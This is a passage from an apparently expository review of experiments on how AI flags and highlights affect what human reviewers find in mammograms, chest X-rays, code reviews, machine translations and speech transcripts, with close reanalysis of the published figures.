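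The software gave only middling scores to four of the cancers, and the results for these faintly suggest the opposite effect. Radiologists recalled them in 22 of 48 readings unaided and in 19 of 48 with AI. Most of the loss came from one woman, whom eight of the 12 radiologists recalled unaided and four recalled with AI.

### Cancers that the software misses

Gommers's thesis also reports a second experiment, in which nine radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. The researchers chose many mammograms that the software got wrong, including cancers with low scores and healthy women with high scores. AI raised the area under the curve from 0.90 to 0.97 where the software was right and lowered it from 0.38 to 0.23 or less where the software was wrong. In the second group, the area was below 0.5 even without AI because many of the cancers looked harmless and many of the healthy breasts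 looked suspicious. The drop shows that the software's mistakes misled radiologists, but the area under the curve combines missed cancers with false flags.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with AI while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI.

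That loss is larger than the one among Moher's participants, and these readers were professionals with a median of 14 years' experience. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a fall of only about 6%. The fixation rate is weak evidence of where people look, but it fell much less than sensitivity did, which suggests that the readers mostly saw the same things and judged them differently. That would fit the Dutch finding that radiologists had looked at most of the cancers they missed.

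The readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the software had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them with AI and 21% without. A case described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests one reason a false flag might make readers less suspicious. The software had put three marks on a healthy woman's mammogram, with scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers chose to recall her without AI, and two did with it. Readers may have taken the low scores to mean that the software had assessed those areas and rated them as low risk.

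The order of the rounds could also explain these results, because every reader did the unaided round first. If readers were less inclined to recall anyone the second time, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, as both of these groups did. A change of 32 points seems too large to be due to the order alone, but it is unclear from this design how much the order contributed.

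### Chest X-rays that radiologists searched more widely

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of the Dutch result on coverage. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, of which 120 showed a single nodule or mass. Of these 120, 96 had a box in the correct place, 12 had a box in the wrong place, and 12 had no box. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to imitate software with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the radiologists those figures.

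On the 96 X-rays with a correct box, the radiologists covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs than on the same X-rays without boxes, and all three covered more. They reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer and took 4.9 seconds longer in total. Matsumoto and colleagues describe the pattern as "find fast, verify thoroughly".

To measure coverage, Gommers and colleagues counted the area around each point where the eyes rested, while Matsumoto and colleagues counted every small square of lung that the gaze crossed, including places the eyes may only have passed over. This difference is one reason typical coverage was between 47% and 86% in Matsumoto's Japanese study and about 10% in Gommers's Dutch one. It doesn't explain why coverage changed in opposite directions in the two studies.

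The order of the sessions might explain why the two studies found opposite effects on how much of the image radiologists looked at. The Dutch radiologists read unaided first and with AI second. The Japanese radiologists read with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. In both studies, they looked at less of the image the second time. Radiologists may search less widely once they have already searched an image or got used to the task, with or without the software.

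Order alone can't explain the Dutch study's results, since total reading time didn't fall in the second session. The radiologists also covered less of the breast after switching on the marks (4.7%) than before (7.5%), though people would probably look at less of an image they had already looked round anyway. Neither study can settle the matter. Half of the readers should have started with the software and half without it, as in a crossover trial.

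Matsumoto and colleagues analysed gaze only where the box was correct, but they also report how many nodules each radiologist found where it was not. The table shows the 24 nodules that had no box on them. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction from the radiologists' overall sensitivity.

| | No box on the X-ray: found in the session with boxes | The same 12 nodules: found in the session without boxes | Box in the wrong place: found in the session with boxes | The same 12 nodules: found in the session without boxes |
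|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Radiologist 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Radiologist 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 17 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 21 of 36 |

Together, the three radiologists found 44% of the unboxed nodules in the session with boxes and 57% in the session without them. The whole drop came from Radiologist 2, who found 16 unboxed nodules without boxes and 2 with them. The other two found a few more with boxes than without.

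Radiologist 2 agreed with the software on 95% of the X-rays. With the boxes, this reader found 95 of the 96 correctly marked nodules, up from 79. The loss of 14 offset most of that gain of 16, so net detection rose only from 79.2% to 80.8%, even though the boxes had greatly changed how this reader worked.

Gaze coverage would not have revealed the problem either. On the correctly marked X-rays, Radiologist 2's typical coverage rose from 46.8% to 52.9% with boxes, and the other two radiologists' coverage also rose. Reading time was a clearer sign, since Radiologist 2 typically spent 5 seconds on an X-ray with a correct box, while the others spent 13 or more.

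These results come from three readers, 24 unboxed nodules and a fixed order, so they can't be used to estimate how common such a radiologist is. But they show that an average across readers can be misleading. If one reviewer in three trusts the software almost completely and the others barely change, the average will show mild narrowing that describes none of them.

### From images to text

The letter experiments are probably the best evidence that narrowing depends partly on expectations. People learn how often the flags are right and search accordingly, and there is no obvious reason this should apply only to pictures. A lawyer who has used a good contract checker for six months has had much more practice trusting it than Moher's participants got from 300 displays.

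Eye movements are a less reliable guide to how people review text. A radiologist can take in a large part of a breast at a glance, and may notice an unusual shape without looking directly at it. To notice a wrong date in a paragraph, a reviewer has to read the sentence and remember the date given elsewhere. Skipping text should therefore lead to more missed errors than skipping part of a mammogram. A 30-page report is more like the lung CT scans, where radiologists almost never found a nodule they hadn't looked near.

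A reviewer may look at a line and still miss the error in it, as the radiologists missed cancers they had looked at for more than a second.

Many errors in documents also aren't in any one place. If the total on page 4 contradicts the table on page 12, a reviewer can look at both pages and still not compare them. A flag on the total might even widen the search by sending the reviewer to a table they would otherwise have skipped. The letter displays had no equivalent, because each T was in a single place, either inside the circle or outside it.

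A missing fact has no location in the text for a reviewer to look at. An eye-tracker can record that a reviewer read every word of a discharge summary, but not whether they noticed that it never mentions the patient's allergy.

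## Experiments with code reviewers

Code review is a better guide than mammography to how flags might affect someone reading a 30-page report, because code is text and a reviewer usually has to read it line by line to find problems. Before a change goes into a program, another programmer reads it, comments on particular lines, and approves it or asks for corrections. Software can now write the first comments, and a few experiments have measured what reviewers then find for themselves.

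### Starting from a GPT-4 review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience to review small programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list, that were 75 to 528 lines long. The researchers planted 48 errors in 12 programs. About 70% were problems that made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match what the code did. The rest made the program behave wrongly. None of the errors was as easy to notice as a crash.

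The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions:

- They had no machine review.
- They started from a review that GPT-4 had written in response to a one-sentence prompt.
- They started from a review that listed every planted error and nothing else. The researchers wrote it themselves, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers that software had produced it.

Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments in the machine review and add their own. Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition.

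| | No machine review | GPT-4 review | Review listing every planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the machine review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Machine issues that reviewers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted errors found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Total time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

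With GPT-4's help, reviewers reported about 50% more issues but found no more of the planted errors. The figures are averages, except for the planted errors found.

On average, reviewers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. (The averages in the table imply about 81%, so the 89% is probably an average of each review's percentage.) The only test of an issue was whether the reviewer kept it, so some of the extra issues could have been false flags that reviewers accepted.

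Many of the issues that GPT-4 raised were minor. Two developers from outside the experiment rated issues from 1 (need not be fixed before approval) to 3 (must be fixed). The planted errors averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only modestly, though they gave opposite extremes in just 5% of cases. In one comment that both rated as minor, GPT-4 suggested explaining code that was already fairly clear. GPT-4 missed a serious bug in a number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16.

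Reviewers given either kind of machine review took about 15 minutes longer on average, although the differences could be due to chance. Even those given the complete list, in which every comment was correct, spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote their reviews from scratch. If reviewers had been limited to an hour, they would have had to spend less time reading the code.

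Reviewers who were shown every planted error were only slightly more confident than reviewers who typically found half, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor indicator of how much they have missed.

### What reviewers found beyond the machine's comments

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted errors on average. If reviewers kept all of these and ended up with 50%, they found about 14% of the errors that GPT-4 missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points), whereas unaided reviewers found half of all the planted errors. Tufano and colleagues conclude that seeing the automated review first biased the reviewers.

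The 14% is a rough figure because it comes from subtracting a mean (42%) from a median (50%). If the aided reviewers found 60% of the planted errors on average, which is possible with a median of 50%, they would have found 31% of the errors GPT-4 missed. They may also have deleted some of GPT-4's correct comments. If they kept only 89% of the planted errors it had flagged, they must have found about 22% of the errors it missed to reach 50% overall.

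GPT-4 may also have missed the errors that people find hardest, but this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, unaided reviewers would also have found only 14% of the errors that GPT-4 missed, and they would have needed to find every error it flagged to reach 50% overall. With the more generous figure of 22%, they would still have needed to find 89% of the errors it flagged. Some narrowing is the more natural explanation if the averages are roughly right.

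The experiment was small, so the averages may be wrong. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for the program, the type of error and the reviewer's experience, estimates almost identical odds of finding a planted error with and without GPT-4's review, but with a wide margin of error. For an error that half of unaided reviewers would find, the model is consistent with anything from a third to two-thirds of aided reviewers finding it. At the top of that range, aided reviewers would have found about 42% of what GPT-4 missed, and there would be little narrowing to explain.

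The programs also contained problems that the researchers hadn't planted, so the third condition allows another test. Reviewers given the complete list of planted errors kept all four on average and ended with 9.6 issues, so they added 5.6 of their own. Unaided reviewers reported 7.7 issues, of which about two would have been planted errors, leaving 5.7 others. A short, accurate list apparently didn't reduce the number of other problems that reviewers reported.

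This comparison is also approximate, and it counts every issue reviewers reported, whether or not it was real. It can't be repeated for the GPT-4 reviews, to which reviewers added 4.7 issues, because GPT-4 had probably already listed some of the issues they would have raised themselves.

### Comments on the same lines

Tufano and colleagues also counted the lines of code that reviewers commented on. Across all 24 reviews in each condition, unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines, reviewers with GPT-4's review on 371, and reviewers with the complete list on 407. The number of lines per review did not differ reliably between the conditions, so these totals are not good evidence that aided reviewers examined less of the code.

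The totals fell because the reviewers' comments overlapped more. Two people who each comment on 20 lines cover 40 lines together if they choose different ones, but only 20 if they choose the same ones. For one Java program, Tufano and colleagues show the comments of three unaided reviewers and three who had GPT-4's review. Each of the unaided reviewers raised issues in places that neither of the others mentioned, eight issues in total. Only two of the aided reviewers did so, raising three such issues between them.

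Some overlap was inevitable because everyone who reviewed a program in the GPT-4 condition started with the same comments and kept most of them. The line counts show that reviewers converged on the same places, but comments are only a rough guide to attention, so the counts don't show that reviewers read the rest less carefully.

Convergence matters most when several people review the same code. If two unaided reviewers each find half of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they find 75%. If both instead start from a machine review that flags 42% of the errors, and each finds 14% of the others, each still finds about half, but together they find only about 57% because the second reviewer adds much less. Real reviewers' misses are partly related even without flags, because some errors are hard for everyone, so the actual loss would be smaller.

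The researchers recommend showing an automated review only after the reviewer has finished, which would also preserve these differences between reviewers.

### A comment that helped reviewers find more

An earlier experiment found little sign of this harm. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested priming directly by pointing out one type of bug and checking whether reviewers found others. The 85 participants, most of them professional programmers, each reviewed one of two code changes online. Each change contained three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. Some participants, chosen at random, saw a comment from a previous reviewer that correctly described one of the matching pair, and the rest saw no comment.

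One type of bug was a null error, which occurs when a program tries to use a value that doesn't exist. The other made the program return a wrong result in an unusual case. In the first code change, the comment described a null error involving a value that another part of the program passes in. Reviewers rarely check for this because they expect the other part to have done so. In the second change, the comment described a wrong result, which reviewers normally look for.

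| Bug that the comment did not mention | Found with the comment visible | Found with no comment |
|---|---|---|
| First change: the other null error | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change: the wrong result | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change: the other wrong result | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change: the null error | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment about an unusual bug made reviewers far more likely to find a second bug of that kind. The other differences could all be due to chance. Spadini and colleagues conclude that such comments act as reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs.

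The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. Across the two code changes, reviewers found the bug of the other type 63% of the time with a comment and 71% without one. With so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 11. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample would probably have confirmed only a trivial effect. But for the first change alone, the drop was 15 points, which would matter if it were real.

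Even so, the comments did not cause narrowing overall. Reviewers who saw a comment found 58% of the bugs it didn't mention, compared with 48% for reviewers who saw none. Most of that gain came from the second null error. A flag can therefore help reviewers find bugs elsewhere if it reminds them of something they weren't checking.

### Why the results may differ

One explanation is the number of comments. Spadini's reviewers had one comment to read, while Tufano's had a GPT-4 review that raised about nine issues. The review listing every planted error falls between these, with about four issues, all of them correct, and it did not noticeably reduce what reviewers found elsewhere. A few good comments may take up little attention and a long list of minor ones a lot, which would explain the results. But the lists differed in quality as well as length, so the results don't prove this.

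Reviewers may also have expected fewer errors in the code GPT-4's review didn't mention, because a detailed review of the whole program looks more complete than a comment on one bug. Tufano and colleagues did not ask reviewers how much they thought GPT-4 would miss, so their experiment can't test this explanation. The confidence ratings give it little support, since reviewers with GPT-4's review were hardly more confident than the others.

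The two experiments also differed in how the unflagged errors were determined. Spadini and colleagues chose which bug to point out, and the remaining bugs were the same for everyone. In Tufano's experiment, the unflagged errors depended on what GPT-4 flagged, and the researchers don't report how often unaided reviewers found those errors.

Spadini's comments supposedly came from a person, so they may not tell us how people react to software. A much larger experiment suggests that this matters less than one might expect. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review code that included a proposed fix, which they could accept or reject. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the fix was labeled as coming from a person or from AI. They found no reliable effect of the label on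 people's decisions. More complex code made people accept more incorrect fixes, which is a commission error. However, the experiment measured what people did with the proposed fix, not how carefully they searched the rest of the code.

Risk scores, another kind of aid, suggest where to look without supplying comments to accept. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024) gave some reviewers Gherald, a tool that scores the risk of a code change from its author's experience and from past bugs in the files and methods it touches. The 48 participants each reviewed three changes to a real Java library, and the researchers knew from its later history which changes had introduced bugs.

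Reviewers with Gherald found 30% of the known defects on average, compared with 12% for reviewers without it. Of the 26 reviewers with Gherald, 13 found at least one defect, compared with 5 of the 22 without it. The researchers had calculated that they needed 106 participants but had only 48, and the result was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.03), so it needs repeating. They also didn't separate defects in the high-risk code from defects elsewhere, so reviewers with Gherald could have missed more defects in the low-risk code even though they found more overall.

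Even without such a tool, reviewers give some files more attention than others. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. A risk score on a file near the end of the list might draw a tired reviewer's attention to code they would otherwise skim.

### Code labelled as AI-written

Companies increasingly label AI-written code so that reviewers know to be careful with it. Unlike a flag, the label doesn't claim that the code contains an error, but it could change attention in a similar way. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze. Some passages were labelled as chatbot-generated and shown with the prompt that had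 supposedly produced them, though people had written all the code. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer. On one 25-line passage they spent about 15 extra seconds, an increase of 60%, while on very short passages the label made almost no difference. The length of their eye movements did not change. The researchers treat short movements as a sign of careful reading and long ones as a sign of skimming, so they conclude that participants didn't read the labelled code more thoroughly. That seems a little strict, because someone who reads the same lines twice at the same pace has also checked them more carefully, and eye movement length would not show it.

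In interviews, 12 of the 32 reviewers said they also applied different criteria to the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. This is close to priming, but the effect depended on what each reviewer already believed about AI. The same label could therefore make one reviewer more likely to catch a logic bug and another less likely.

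The prompt gave some reviewers a new way to check the code. Five participants treated it as a list of requirements and repeatedly checked the code against it. Seven used it as documentation, and two did both. A prompt could help reviewers notice that something is missing, because it describes what the code was supposed to do.

Khojah and colleagues planted bugs to make the task realistic, but they didn't measure how many the participants found. They traced each participant's gaze across whole files to see how people worked, but they estimated the label's effect on reading time only for the passages that carried a label for some participants. Participants may have taken the extra seconds from the rest of the file or simply spent longer on the review. Khojah and colleagues mention an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to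 its tests when they believed a machine had written the patch.

### Current AI reviewers

Tufano's GPT-4 reviewer worked from one program and one short prompt. Newer systems can search the rest of the project, run development tools and propose several possible bugs. They should be able to flag more, but research on how they affect human reviewers is behind their development. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests how well AI reviewers find bugs, still cites Tufano's experiment as its evidence on how such reviews influence people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias among reviewers as a question that still needs controlled studies. The experiments with CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code, date from the same period as Tufano's.

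Researchers do have evidence of how much current systems leave for people to find. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% reported that AI comments missed some important issues at least half of the time, and 53% said that the comments were too long or complicated at least half of the time.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. In 109 of the 139 cases (78%) where a human and an AI system both reviewed the same AI-written file, the human raised a concern that the AI had missed. The researchers also gave three AI reviewers the changes that people had reviewed, along with access to the whole project. The best one raised 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised.

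That figure probably understates how useful the AI reviewers were, because it counts only matches with what people wrote and leaves out valid concerns that no human raised. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), for example, ChatGPT repeated only 10% of human reviewers' comments on ordinary code, but about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. Instruction files are also an unusual case, because whether a rule belongs in one is often a matter of judgment.

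If an AI reviewer does flag only about 4% of the errors that matter, even a slight drop in the share of unflagged errors that human reviewers catch would cancel its benefit. Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of errors unaided and 85% of flagged errors. With the AI, they would catch fewer than 50% overall if their catch rate on unflagged errors fell below about 48.5%. An experiment with a few dozen developers could not detect a drop that small.

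AI and human reviewers also comment on different things. In the instruction files, 19.0% of the AI reviewers' comments were about formatting, compared with 2.8% of the human ones. Only 5.4% of the AI reviewers' comments were about what was missing, compared with 24.6% of the human ones. In Spadini's experiment, the comment that helped was about something reviewers don't normally check. Most reviewers can already see bad formatting, so a single comment asking whether something is missing might improve the rest of the review more than a long list of formatting corrections.

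## Experiments with translators and text annotators

Translators who correct machine translations work much like code reviewers, except that they check each line against an original in another language. They also fix the errors they find, so researchers can log whether each change fell inside or outside a highlight.

### Thirteen planted errors

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, asked 24 professional translators to correct machine translations from English, 12 into Italian and 12 into Dutch. The 325 short passages came from social media posts and the abstracts of biomedical papers. In each language, three translators worked in each of four conditions:

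- They saw no highlights.
- They saw human highlights. Three other translators had already corrected the texts, and the researchers highlighted whatever at least two of them had changed.
- They saw uncertainty highlights, which marked the words that the translation software was least sure of.
- They saw trained-model highlights, from a model that had learned from errors people had marked in other translations.

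The researchers first timed everyone on a few practice texts and used the times to put a fast, an average and a slow translator in each group of three. They also planted the same 13 serious errors in both languages, such as swapped numbers and wrong acronyms. Each condition had six translators, three per language, which gave it 78 chances to correct a planted error.

| | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected |
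|---|---|---|
| No highlights | – | 44% |
| Human highlights | 65% | 63% |
| Uncertainty highlights | 100% | 60% |
| Trained-model highlights | 62% | 60% |

Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 19 percentage points more of the planted errors than translators without them. Highlights that marked more of the errors didn't lead to more corrections, though. The uncertainty highlights marked every planted error in both languages, and translators still left 40% of the errors uncorrected. One error removed the "no" from a sentence reporting no significant differences. Half of the translators without highlights fixed it, but only a third of those with uncertainty highlights did. Translators with uncertainty highlights saw 16–20% of the text highlighted and changed only 20–25% of what was highlighted, so they may have doubted the correct highlights too.

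Sarti and colleagues also list which planted errors each kind of highlight marked, which allows a rough test of narrowing. The table groups the errors by whether the trained model highlighted them.

| Planted errors | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with trained-model highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Six highlighted in both languages | 61% | 78% |
| Four highlighted in one language | 21% | 52% |
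| Three highlighted in neither language | 39% | 36% |

Translators found about as many of the unhighlighted errors with highlights as without, but two of the three errors showed opposite results. One was text that was not in the original. All six translators without highlights corrected it, but only three of the six with highlights did. The other was a wrong acronym, which nobody without highlights corrected but about a quarter of the translators with highlights did. The same sentence contained a second wrong acronym that the model had highlighted for the Italian translators, which may have led them to check both. Three errors and six people per condition are far too few to rule out a large effect in either direction.

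### Edits outside the highlights

The logs of edits are much larger than the set of planted errors. For each group, Sarti and colleagues report P(E|H), the share of highlighted text that translators changed, and Λ_E, which is how many times likelier they were to change highlighted text than unhighlighted text. Dividing one by the other gives the share of unhighlighted text that they changed:

P(E|not H) = P(E|H) / Λ_E

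All the figures in this table are calculated from the paper's published averages. For example, Dutch translators with human highlights changed 26% of the highlighted text, 4.33 times the rate elsewhere, so they changed about 6% of the rest. The researchers also laid each set of highlights over the work of the translators who had seen none, so the same calculation gives the share of the same text that they changed without highlights.

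| Share of unhighlighted text changed | Italian, highlights shown | Italian, no highlights shown | Dutch, highlights shown | Dutch, no highlights shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 8% | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| Uncertainty highlights | 11% | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| Trained-model highlights | 14% | 4% | 7% | 12% |

If edits are a fair sign of attention, highlights narrowed translators' attention in the Dutch experiment, where those with highlights changed a third to nearly a half less of the unhighlighted text than those without. But in the Italian experiment, translators with highlights changed about three times as much of the unhighlighted text as those without, as if the highlights had made them more willing to edit everything.

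In both languages, people who saw highlights changed highlighted text two to almost five times as often as the rest of the text, so the results for the two languages would have looked alike without the group that saw no highlights.

Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may explain why the results differed between the two languages. A simpler possibility is that the three Dutch translators without highlights were not typical. Each speed group contained only one translator without highlights, so the paper's breakdown of edits by speed shows how much each of the three edited.

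| Dutch translators without highlights | Share of abstracts changed | Share of social media posts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2% | 7% |
| Average | 19% | 32% |
| Slow | 10% | 18% |

The average-speed translator rewrote nearly a third of the social media text. The other two changed about 4% of the unhighlighted text in abstracts and 9% in posts, compared with 5–7% and 7–11% for the translators who saw highlights. Leaving out this one translator therefore removes the Dutch narrowing, although the comparison is uneven because the other groups keep their average-speed translators.

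The evidence for the Italian rise is stronger. In every speed group, and for both kinds of text, the Italian translator without highlights edited less than the group as a whole, though there were only three such translators. The researchers balanced the groups by speed, but two equally fast translators can differ greatly in how much they like to rewrite.

### More edits, but not always fewer errors

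A translator who rewords a perfectly good sentence has made an edit without correcting an error. To measure what the edits achieved, other professional translators marked the errors that remained in a random sample of 148 passages. These are the average counts, with minor and major errors added together:

| Errors remaining | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation before editing | 150 | 134 |
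| Edited without highlights | 98 | 101 |
| Edited with human highlights | 44 | 120 |
| Edited with uncertainty highlights | 119 | 84 |
| Edited with trained-model highlights | 99 | 134 |

The Italian translators with trained-model highlights changed more than three times as much of the unhighlighted text as those without highlights, but left as many errors. The Dutch translators with uncertainty highlights changed less of the unhighlighted text than those without, yet left fewer errors. Edit rates are therefore a poor measure of how many errors people missed. Differences between individual translators probably explain some of these results, since each figure averages the work of three people.

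Most of the translators who saw highlights said that these had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Results on the planted errors suggest they were wrong. Some added that they had ignored the highlights and checked every sentence because the highlights missed errors, so a checker with visible flaws can keep reviewers from checking only what it flags.

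### Nonsense that the AI left unmarked

The strongest evidence against narrowing in text comes from people who grade translations. For *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) hired 21 professional translators to judge English-to-German translations by marking the errors in each passage and then scoring it from 0 to 100. When the translators had AI assistance, a GPT-4-based checker had already highlighted possible errors. It was set to mark too many possible errors rather than too few, and the translators could remove or change its marks and add their own.

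In 12% of passages, the researchers corrupted part of the translation and made sure the AI did not flag it. Annotators who saw the AI's flags marked the corrupted part 71% of the time, compared with 56% for annotators who worked without them.

But the errors were very conspicuous. In the paper's example, a sentence about someone postponing a meeting ends with "squirrels are never" instead of "again yesterday". Errors like this test whether annotators read the unmarked text at all, but reveal little about whether they would notice a wrong date or a missing "not" in it.

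Surprisingly, annotators without AI marked such errors only 56% of the time. Each annotator also saw the uncorrupted translation at another point in the task, so the researchers could check whether the corrupted one got a lower score. The scores suggest that annotators often noticed the nonsense without marking it.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the corrupted part | 56% | 71% |
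| Marked more errors in the corrupted version | 54% | 61% |
| Gave the corrupted version a lower score | 86% | 76% |
| Average score, original version | 79.5 | 75.8 |
| Average score, corrupted version | 52.6 | 52.6 |

Annotators without AI did better by the scores. The marks may partly measure how willing people were to mark anything. Annotators without AI marked 0.45 errors per passage, while those with AI ended up with 1.63, most of which the AI had supplied. Someone who sees several errors already marked may feel that the new one needs a mark too, while someone starting with an unmarked passage may just give it a low score. The scores are also flawed because the AI's marks lowered the original version's score too, leaving less room for a difference. Together, the measures don't show narrowing, but they don't show that the AI made people more observant either.

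The test may also have kept annotators alert. They accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before a corrupted passage and 73% in the document just after. Obvious misses by the AI, which appeared in about one of every eight passages, seem to have made annotators trust it less for a while. Seeing such misses should counteract narrowing, but annotators rarely see them in ordinary work.

Zouhar and colleagues found that annotators made about as many changes to the AI's marks at the end of the task as at the beginning, and concluded that people did not become complacent with practice. But the many reminders may have kept the annotators alert, so people who get fewer reminders might still become complacent.

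Passages without any AI marks are the closest equivalent to an unflagged page. They made up 24% of the total, and annotators added no errors to 88% of them. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the checker misses little. It is also what would happen if annotators took the absence of marks to mean that a passage was fine. They were much likelier to add something to a passage that the AI had already marked:

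| Errors the AI had marked | Passages where annotators added at least one error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 35% |

Bad translations tend to have several errors, so this pattern could arise even if the marks had no effect. But if the marks satisfied people and made them stop looking, one would expect a different pattern.

The researchers suggest skipping the unmarked passages, which would save almost a quarter of the annotation budget. When they gave all of these passages a perfect score, only one comparison between two translation systems changed. Skipping them makes sense for ranking systems, where a few missed errors average out, but much less sense for a translator checking a medicine leaflet, where any errors in the unmarked text would remain.

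### Spell-checkers and dictation

Two older experiments with simpler software found clearer signs of narrowing. In one from 2005, 65 students edited a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five correct phrases that it flagged by mistake, and five errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out".

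The researchers compared students who had scored above and below the median on standardized verbal tests. With the checker off, the stronger students found many more of the errors it would have missed than the weaker students did. With the checker on, the stronger students left nearly twice as many of these errors uncorrected as they had with it off, and did no better than the weaker students.

Both groups also accepted the software's suggestions on false flags, which made correct phrases wrong. The test was small, with five unflagged errors in a single letter. But these students had probably used spell-checkers for years, so they already had a habit of trust that most laboratory participants have no time to develop.

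Dictation allows a more exact measurement because the researchers know what the speaker was supposed to say. For *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008), Vertanen and Kristensson had 16 people read short paragraphs aloud and then click on every mistake in the software's transcript. For half of the paragraphs, the software underlined low-confidence words in red, with a stronger red for lower confidence. The researchers did not plant any of the mistakes.

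| | Found without underlining | Found with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the software was unsure of | 81% | 92% |
| Errors that it was confident about, with no visible underline | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

Underlining helped people find the marked errors (p = 0.001). They found fewer of the unmarked ones, although that loss could be due to chance (p = 0.085). Without underlining, people found both kinds of error about equally often, so the software was not simply marking the easy ones. The gain on each marked error equals the loss on each unmarked error, so underlining breaks even when the software marks about 50% of the errors. The overall figure of 84% implies that it marked roughly 62%, enough for a small gain.

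Newer speech recognition hasn't made the benefit any clearer. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, asked 36 German speakers to correct three-minute transcripts while the recording played once without pausing. Each person corrected one transcript with no underlining, one with about 4% of the words underlined, and one with 13–21% underlined. They corrected about half of the errors in all three conditions.

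With sparse underlining, people had 2.64 times higher odds of correcting an error if it was underlined. If the software underlined half of the errors, people corrected about 60% of the underlined errors and 36% of the others. As the total didn't rise, the underlining may have moved effort from unmarked errors to marked ones. The time limit would explain this, because anyone fixing one word while the recording plays can't listen closely to the next few. Or the underlined errors may have been easier to notice, so people would have corrected them anyway. Kuhn and colleagues compared marked and unmarked errors within each version, but they didn't compare the same unmarked errors when other errors were underlined and when none were, so their results can't separate these explanations.

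Heavier underlining had no reliable effect on which errors people corrected. Of the 16 participants who commented on the underlining, ten found it irritating and seven said they had started to ignore it.

### Highlights that show what to compare

An ordinary highlight in a translation marks a suspicious word, but the reader must find the corresponding part of the original. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) presents software that marks both. It deletes corresponding phrases from the two texts, one pair at a time, and highlights the pair whose removal makes a model rate the texts as most alike in meaning. This suits errors in which a phrase in the translation differs in meaning from its counterpart in the original.

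In one experiment, bilingual speakers looked for subtle differences between English sentences and their French or Spanish translations. For example, where one text mentioned "the title of executive producer", the other might say only "a senior role". People who were shown highlights were more accurate and agreed with each other more often.

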